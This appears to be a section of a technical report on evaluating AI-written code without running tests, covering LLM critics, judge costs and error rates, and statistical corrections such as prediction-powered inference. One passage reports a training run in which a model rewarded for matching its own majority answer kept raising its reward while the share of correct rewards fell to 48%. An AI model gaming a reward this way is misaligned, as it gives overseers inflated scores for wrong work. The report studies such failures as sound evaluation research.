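When tests exist but nobody can run them, for example because an old project no longer builds, a model can read the patch and the tests and predict whether the tests would pass. *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* tried this with Claude 3 Opus, asking about one test at a time, and reports that 84.8% of the predictions were right.

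Always predicting a pass would have matched that figure, because about 85% of the tests passed. The critic recognised only about one failing test in ten. For whole patches, which must pass every new test, it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for always predicting failure.

Newer models are better at predicting test results. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model trained to write a predicted test report chose among eight attempts, raising the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. Plesner and colleagues used predicted test results as the training reward. When a 30-billion-parameter model made the predictions, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. When a 4-billion-parameter model made them, the best score was 70.4%. Each result with predicted tests comes from a single run.

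Some errors are hard to avoid without running the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 explored the project and judged whether a patch was equivalent to the reference solution. When an outside library's source code was missing, the model guessed what a function did from its name. It also identified real differences between patches but wrongly judged them irrelevant to the tests. Running even part of the code would settle many of these cases.

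### Comparing programs when no tests exist

When a task has no tests or reference solution, developers can still have a model write several programs for it and run them on the same inputs. If each input has only one right output and two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

This gives a minimum for the error rate. If each program is wrong with probability $e$, the chance that at least one of two is wrong is at most $2e$. So if a share $d$ of pairs disagree,

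$$e \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

For example, if 30% of pairs disagree, at least 15% of the programs are wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found that comparing the outputs of programs written for the same request could identify about two thirds of incorrect programs, with no false alarms on the average task. This method also ranked models in nearly the same order as a check against known answers. It misses errors that every program shares, such as the same misreading of the request, and it can raise false alarms when the request allows several outputs.

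Agreement is much riskier as a training reward, because a model can get a high reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which a model was rewarded for matching its own majority answer. Over about 260 steps, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% while the reward kept rising. In another study, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of collapse, but only when the researchers targeted particular problems instead of picking them at random.

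## What each grader costs, and how to correct a cheap one

Tests cost very little to run but a lot to prepare. A model judge costs little to set up or run, but someone has to measure how often it is wrong. A small sample of verdicts from a more reliable grader, such as a maintainer or a thorough test suite, can correct the judge's average score without rechecking all the work.

### Set-up costs and prices per verdict

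| Grader | Set-up | Price per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Build and tests | Mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, rarely $20,000, plus the environment | Under 1 cent |
| One judge call | A prompt, a rubric and a trusted sample | 0.05 to 8 cents |
| Judge agents that investigate the code | The same, plus a working environment if they run it | $15 to $25, and about 20 minutes |
| Maintainer's review | Finding willing maintainers and preparing the patches | $50 for half an hour, at an assumed $100 an hour |
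| Merge without a revert | A script that reads the project's records | Almost nothing, after a 90-day wait |

The set-up prices for tests come from an Epoch AI newsletter by Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks. A task here means the instructions and the grader. Environments are priced separately, at about $20,000 for a website replica and about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Coding environments are relatively cheap, because they mostly consist of a project's code at one point in its history. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. At $100 an hour, the 40 hours that developers spent on each FrontierCode task would cost $4,000.

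Running the tests is cheap by comparison. Kim graded all 113 DeepSWE reference solutions for less than a dollar. In 2025 Epoch AI ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on one 32-core machine in 62 to 73 minutes, or about 8 seconds per task, including the time the models took to write their patches.

Sharing environments between tasks reduces the computation and storage needed to set them up. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) calls building a separate environment for every pull request computationally prohibitive at large scale. Its system builds environments for at most ten pull requests per project and tests each of the others in the nearest existing environment. Epoch AI cut the storage for 2,290 SWE-bench environments from 684 to 67 gibibytes, largely by letting tasks from the same project share files. *EnvAgent* (2026) points out that environments also need upkeep as the libraries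 they depend on change.

The price for judge agents is Anthropic's figure for its Code Review product, as reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content*. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code, and a further step checks their findings "against actual code behavior", according to Anthropic's documentation. The product writes comments instead of giving a pass or fail, so its price is only a rough guide to what a judge that runs code would cost.

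Whether tests are worth their set-up cost depends on how often someone uses them. If the tests for a task cost $1,000, they pay for themselves after 20 verdicts compared with $50 maintainer reviews, and after 50 compared with $20 agent reviews. Compared with 8-cent judge calls, they need more than 14,000 verdicts, so the main reason to choose tests over simple judge calls is accuracy.

### Twenty judges compared on cost

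The prices for a single judge call come from Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*. They wrote 100 tickets requesting features for Kill Bill, a billing platform, and had GPT-4.1 write acceptance tests for each. Senior engineers scored from 0 to 100 how fully the tests covered the ticket. Twenty judge configurations then scored the same tests five times each with the same rubric. These are nine of them, with the reasoning setting in brackets:

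| Judge | Average error, in points | Calls that worked first time | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.1 | 96.6% | $1.01 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 6.2 | 99.8% | $78.96 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 7.7 | 100% | $23.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.1 | 100% | $15.23 |
| GPT-5 Nano (low) | 9.7 | 94.0% | $0.74 |
| GPT-5 Nano (high) | 17.0 | 91.0% | $4.66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (low) | 14.0 | 96.6% | $0.75 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low) | 16.8 | 93.8% | $0.45 |
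| GPT-OSS 20B (high) | 18.8 | 85.4% | $0.63 |

Huang and colleagues recommend GPT-4o Mini, which was about as accurate as GPT-5 at about an eightieth of the cost. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference is smaller than GPT-5's variation between runs. More reasoning helped GPT-5 but made GPT-5 Nano and both open models worse.

These results are of little help in choosing a judge for code. The judges scored how well tests covered a ticket and did not look for bugs, which stronger models have been clearly better at finding. All 20 configurations used OpenAI models, as did the system that wrote the tests. The average error of 6 points is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the engineers' scores varied. If nearly all of them fell between 80 and 90, a judge that always gave 85 would do at least as well.

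A call to a judge fails if it times out or returns a reply that software can't read. Retrying adds little to the cost, since even the judge that failed most often needed only about 17% more calls. Leaving out failed items is riskier because calls may fail more often on long or complicated work, which would make the average of the remaining items misleading.

An LLM judge costs more to run on longer work. The coding-agent records in RuVerBench average about 49,000 tokens. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, reading one record costs about 10 cents. Marking ten rubric items in separate calls costs about a dollar, because each call reads the record again.

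### Correcting a score with known error rates

As before, the share of work that a grader passes is $y = a + (1-a-r)\,x$, where $a$ is its false acceptance rate, $r$ its false rejection rate and $x$ the share that is really correct. Subtracting $a$ and dividing by $1-a-r$ gives the true share:

$$x = \frac{y-a}{1-a-r}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

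Take the lowest error rates from Farrag's replication, 1% false acceptances and 3.7% false rejections. If the judge passes 58.2% of an agent's programs, the corrected figure is

$$\frac{0.582-0.01}{1-0.01-0.037} = \frac{0.572}{0.953} \approx 60\%$$

The judge understated the true rate because it wrongly rejected more programs than it wrongly accepted. The two mistakes cancel out when the true rate $x$ equals $a/(a+r)$, which is 21% here. The raw score is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

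The correction is only as good as the error rates. Suppose the same judge now grades patches to large projects, where it accepts 10% of wrong patches and rejects 20% of correct ones. If 60% of the patches are correct, it passes $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 52\%$. Someone who still uses the old rates would calculate

$$\frac{0.52-0.01}{0.953} \approx 53.5\%$$

The correction removes only 1.5 of the 8 points of error, but calling the result "corrected" makes it look more trustworthy than the raw score.

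### Why error rates don't transfer between models

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of correct work changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the work is correct. If that condition always held, a team could measure a judge once and use it on any model, but judges are often worse at spotting one model's mistakes than another's.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the shortcut on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

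| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with trusted answers for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The quantity $1-a-r$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any error in the assumed rates. Prediction-powered inference, explained in the next part, put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead.

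Fiedler recommends measuring $1-a-r$ separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. A shared correction can still mislead when the values look similar. On mathematics questions, the values did not clearly differ, but the shared correction turned Gemma's 0.3-point lead into an 8.9-point deficit.

### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

Prediction-powered inference avoids assumed error rates by measuring the judge's average mistake on the work being graded. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2023. It has four steps:

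1. The judge grades a large set of work, and someone calculates the share it passes.
2. Someone draws a random sample of the same kind of work and gets both the judge's verdict and a trusted verdict on each piece.
3. For each piece in the sample, they subtract the judge's verdict from the trusted one, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and average the differences.
4. They add this average to the judge's pass rate from step 1.

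With $n$ pieces in the large set, $m$ in the trusted sample, and $T_i$ and $J_i$ for the trusted and judge's verdicts on piece $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{x} = y + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(T_i - J_i)$$

Suppose an agent writes 2,200 patches. Maintainers review a random sample of 200, and the judge grades all 2,200. In the sample, maintainers accept 120 patches, of which the judge rejects 24, and reject 80, of which the judge accepts 8. The judge's acceptance rate in the sample is therefore (24 − 8)/200, or 8 percentage points, lower than the maintainers'. The judge accepts 52% of the other 2,000 patches, so the corrected estimate is 52% + 8% = 60%.

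Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, from which the 95% confidence interval follows:

$$\hat{x} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{n}+\frac{s^2}{m}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the differences. The judge was wrong on 32 of the 200 patches, so $s^2 = 0.16 - 0.08^2 = 0.154$. The margin is 5.9 points, which gives an interval from 54.1% to 65.9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the trusted sample, so even a million judge verdicts would only reduce the margin to 5.4 points.

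A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{T} + \lambda\,(y - \bar{J})$$

$\bar{T}$ and $\bar{J}$ are the pass rates of the trusted grader and the judge in the sample. If the judge passes 54% of the sample but 52% of the large set, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the formula lowers the trusted pass rate. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple version. The best $\lambda$ here is about 0.61.

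The methods differ considerably in precision. The last column gives the number of trusted verdicts that would be equally precise without a judge:

| Method, with the same 200 trusted verdicts | Margin, in points | Equivalent trusted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted verdicts alone | ±6.8 | 200 |
| Error-rate formula, with rates measured on the sample | ±7.8 | 150 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple version | ±5.9 | 269 |
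| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±5.1 | 350 |

In this example the error-rate formula is worse than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that with large samples even the simple version of prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the formula. A team that has trusted grades for a random sample of the work should use prediction-powered inference. The formula is useful as a rough adjustment when somebody else has measured the judge's error rates and nobody can check the new work.

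### Why high agreement doesn't make correction unnecessary

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated cases where two conditions are equally good and the judge is biased. A sound test should find a false difference 5% of the time. In one case with pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false differences about 37% of the time. With ratings on a scale, the risk was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, a range conventionally called "almost perfect".

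Random noise makes any difference harder to detect, including a false one. A judge with little noise but a consistent bias produces the same false difference every time, which will show up as statistically significant. Prediction-powered inference kept the false alarm rate near 5% in these simulations.

### How many trusted verdicts a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that a judge can contribute. They proved that with unlimited judge verdicts, each trusted verdict can be worth at most

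$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

trusted verdicts without a judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted ones. They then showed that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the trusted verdict no more often than the evaluated model succeeds (and at least half the time). So a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at the task can save at most half the trusted verdicts.

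For example, suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 patches right and the judge also makes five mistakes. At best, the judge catches all five bad patches and wrongly rejects five good ones, so half its rejections are wrong. Each trusted verdict is then worth the same as 1.9 trusted verdicts without the judge. If the judge misses some of the bad patches, each trusted verdict is worth less than that.

The theorem has several conditions:

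- Verdicts are pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- The people giving trusted verdicts see a uniformly random sample of the work.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, meaning correct on average whatever the judge's errors are. A team that assumes the error rates from an earlier study can do without new trusted verdicts, but risks the kind of mistake Fiedler found.
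- The method treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which pieces of work it finds hard.

The limit rises when judging is much easier than doing the task. It is four instead of two if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and eight if it makes a quarter as many. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, the low error rates from Farrag's replication give a $\rho^2$ of about 0.9, so each trusted verdict could be worth more than nine. Weak models are also easier to evaluate this way. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that pass-or-fail verdicts gave a factor above two only when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B.

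Sampling separately from different groups of tasks might help a little, but in experiments with leading models it rarely saved more than half either. A specialised judge could also escape the limit if there is plenty of data to train it on.

A judge can agree with the trusted verdict most of the time without saving anything. For example, if an agent is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts a random 90% of its patches will agree with the trusted verdict 82% of the time.

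The same calculation applies to any cheap grader, including tests used to predict what maintainers would accept. On METR's unadjusted figures, which count every patch that fails the tests as unacceptable, the squared correlation between test results and maintainers' decisions is about 0.22. Unlimited test results would therefore make 100 maintainer reviews as informative as about 128 reviews without them.

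Weak judges add even less. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If both answers won equally often and the judge's errors were split evenly between them, adding unlimited judge verdicts to 100 human comparisons would give an estimate about as precise as one from 116 human comparisons alone.

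### How many trusted verdicts to collect

Arawjo recommends at least 30 trusted verdicts for each condition, such as each agent, and refuses to calculate corrected results with fewer than 15. The judge's verdicts should have a squared correlation of at least 0.4 with the trusted ones, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, using only the trusted verdicts is better.

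Thirty is enough for the method to behave properly, but not for a precise answer. These are the margins for the judge in the worked example, with 2,000 further patches that only the judge grades:

| Trusted verdicts | Margin without the judge | Margin with the judge, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.5 points | ±12.8 points |
| 100 | ±9.6 | ±7.1 |
| 200 | ±6.8 | ±5.1 |
| 400 | ±4.8 | ±3.7 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±2.5 |

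Comparing two agents takes more trusted verdicts than scoring one. If each agent has 200 trusted verdicts and they work on separate tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 7 points. Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces that margin, because hard tasks lower both scores.

Published sample sizes can be misleading. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 trusted verdicts narrow the interval to less than 10 points. But the judge in that example passes 30% of wrong work and 30% of all work, so the corrected estimate is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't go below zero. If the same judge had passed 50% of all work, 200 verdicts split evenly between right and wrong work would give an interval about 21 points wide.

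### How to choose them

The trusted sample has to be random. If it includes only cases where the judge was unsure or rejected the work, the judge's average mistake in the sample will differ from its average mistake overall. For comparing several agents on the same tasks, Arawjo advises drawing tasks at random and getting trusted verdicts on every agent's attempt at each one.

The sample must also exclude any examples used to write the judge's prompt. If someone adjusts the prompt until the disagreements on those examples disappear, the judge will look better on them than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

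A team that needs the two error rates for the formula can choose how many right and wrong pieces to check. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten of each, then checking more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For the judge in the worked example, the best split is two right pieces for every wrong one. Ten is a very small pilot, though, because a judge that rejects 10% of right work would still have a 35% chance of making no mistakes on ten right pieces.

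A judge can agree perfectly with a small sample of trusted verdicts and still make errors. If it matches all 30 verdicts in a sample, its true error rate could be nearly 10%, but prediction-powered inference would make no correction. Arawjo provisionally suggests adding two invented items per condition, one for each direction of error, and disclosing this.

The correction only aligns the judge's average with the trusted verdicts, so if those verdicts come from one strict maintainer, the corrected score measures what that maintainer would accept.

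### When to measure again

After changing the judge's version or prompt, the team can run the new judge on the stored sample and recalculate, without collecting new trusted verdicts. The team needs new trusted verdicts when it grades a new agent, because a judge's errors depend on which agent wrote the work. It also needs them for a new kind of task, or for a model that has been training against the judge.

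Between full measurements, a small regular check can catch large changes in the judge's error rates. Suppose a team believes its judge has the 1% and 3.7% error rates, so about 2.6% of its verdicts would be wrong on an agent that is right 60% of the time. Each month the team gets trusted verdicts on 30 random pieces of work and measures the judge again if three or more differ from the judge's verdicts. If the error rates haven't changed, the check gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If they have risen to 10% and 20%, it detects the change about 88% of the time, but detecting smaller changes requires larger samples.

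The judge's price advantage shrinks with each new agent it grades. At $50 per review, the 200 trusted verdicts needed for each agent cost $10,000. Tests for 100 tasks, at $1,000 per task, cost $100,000 once. After ten agents, the two approaches cost about the same, excluding repairs to the tests.
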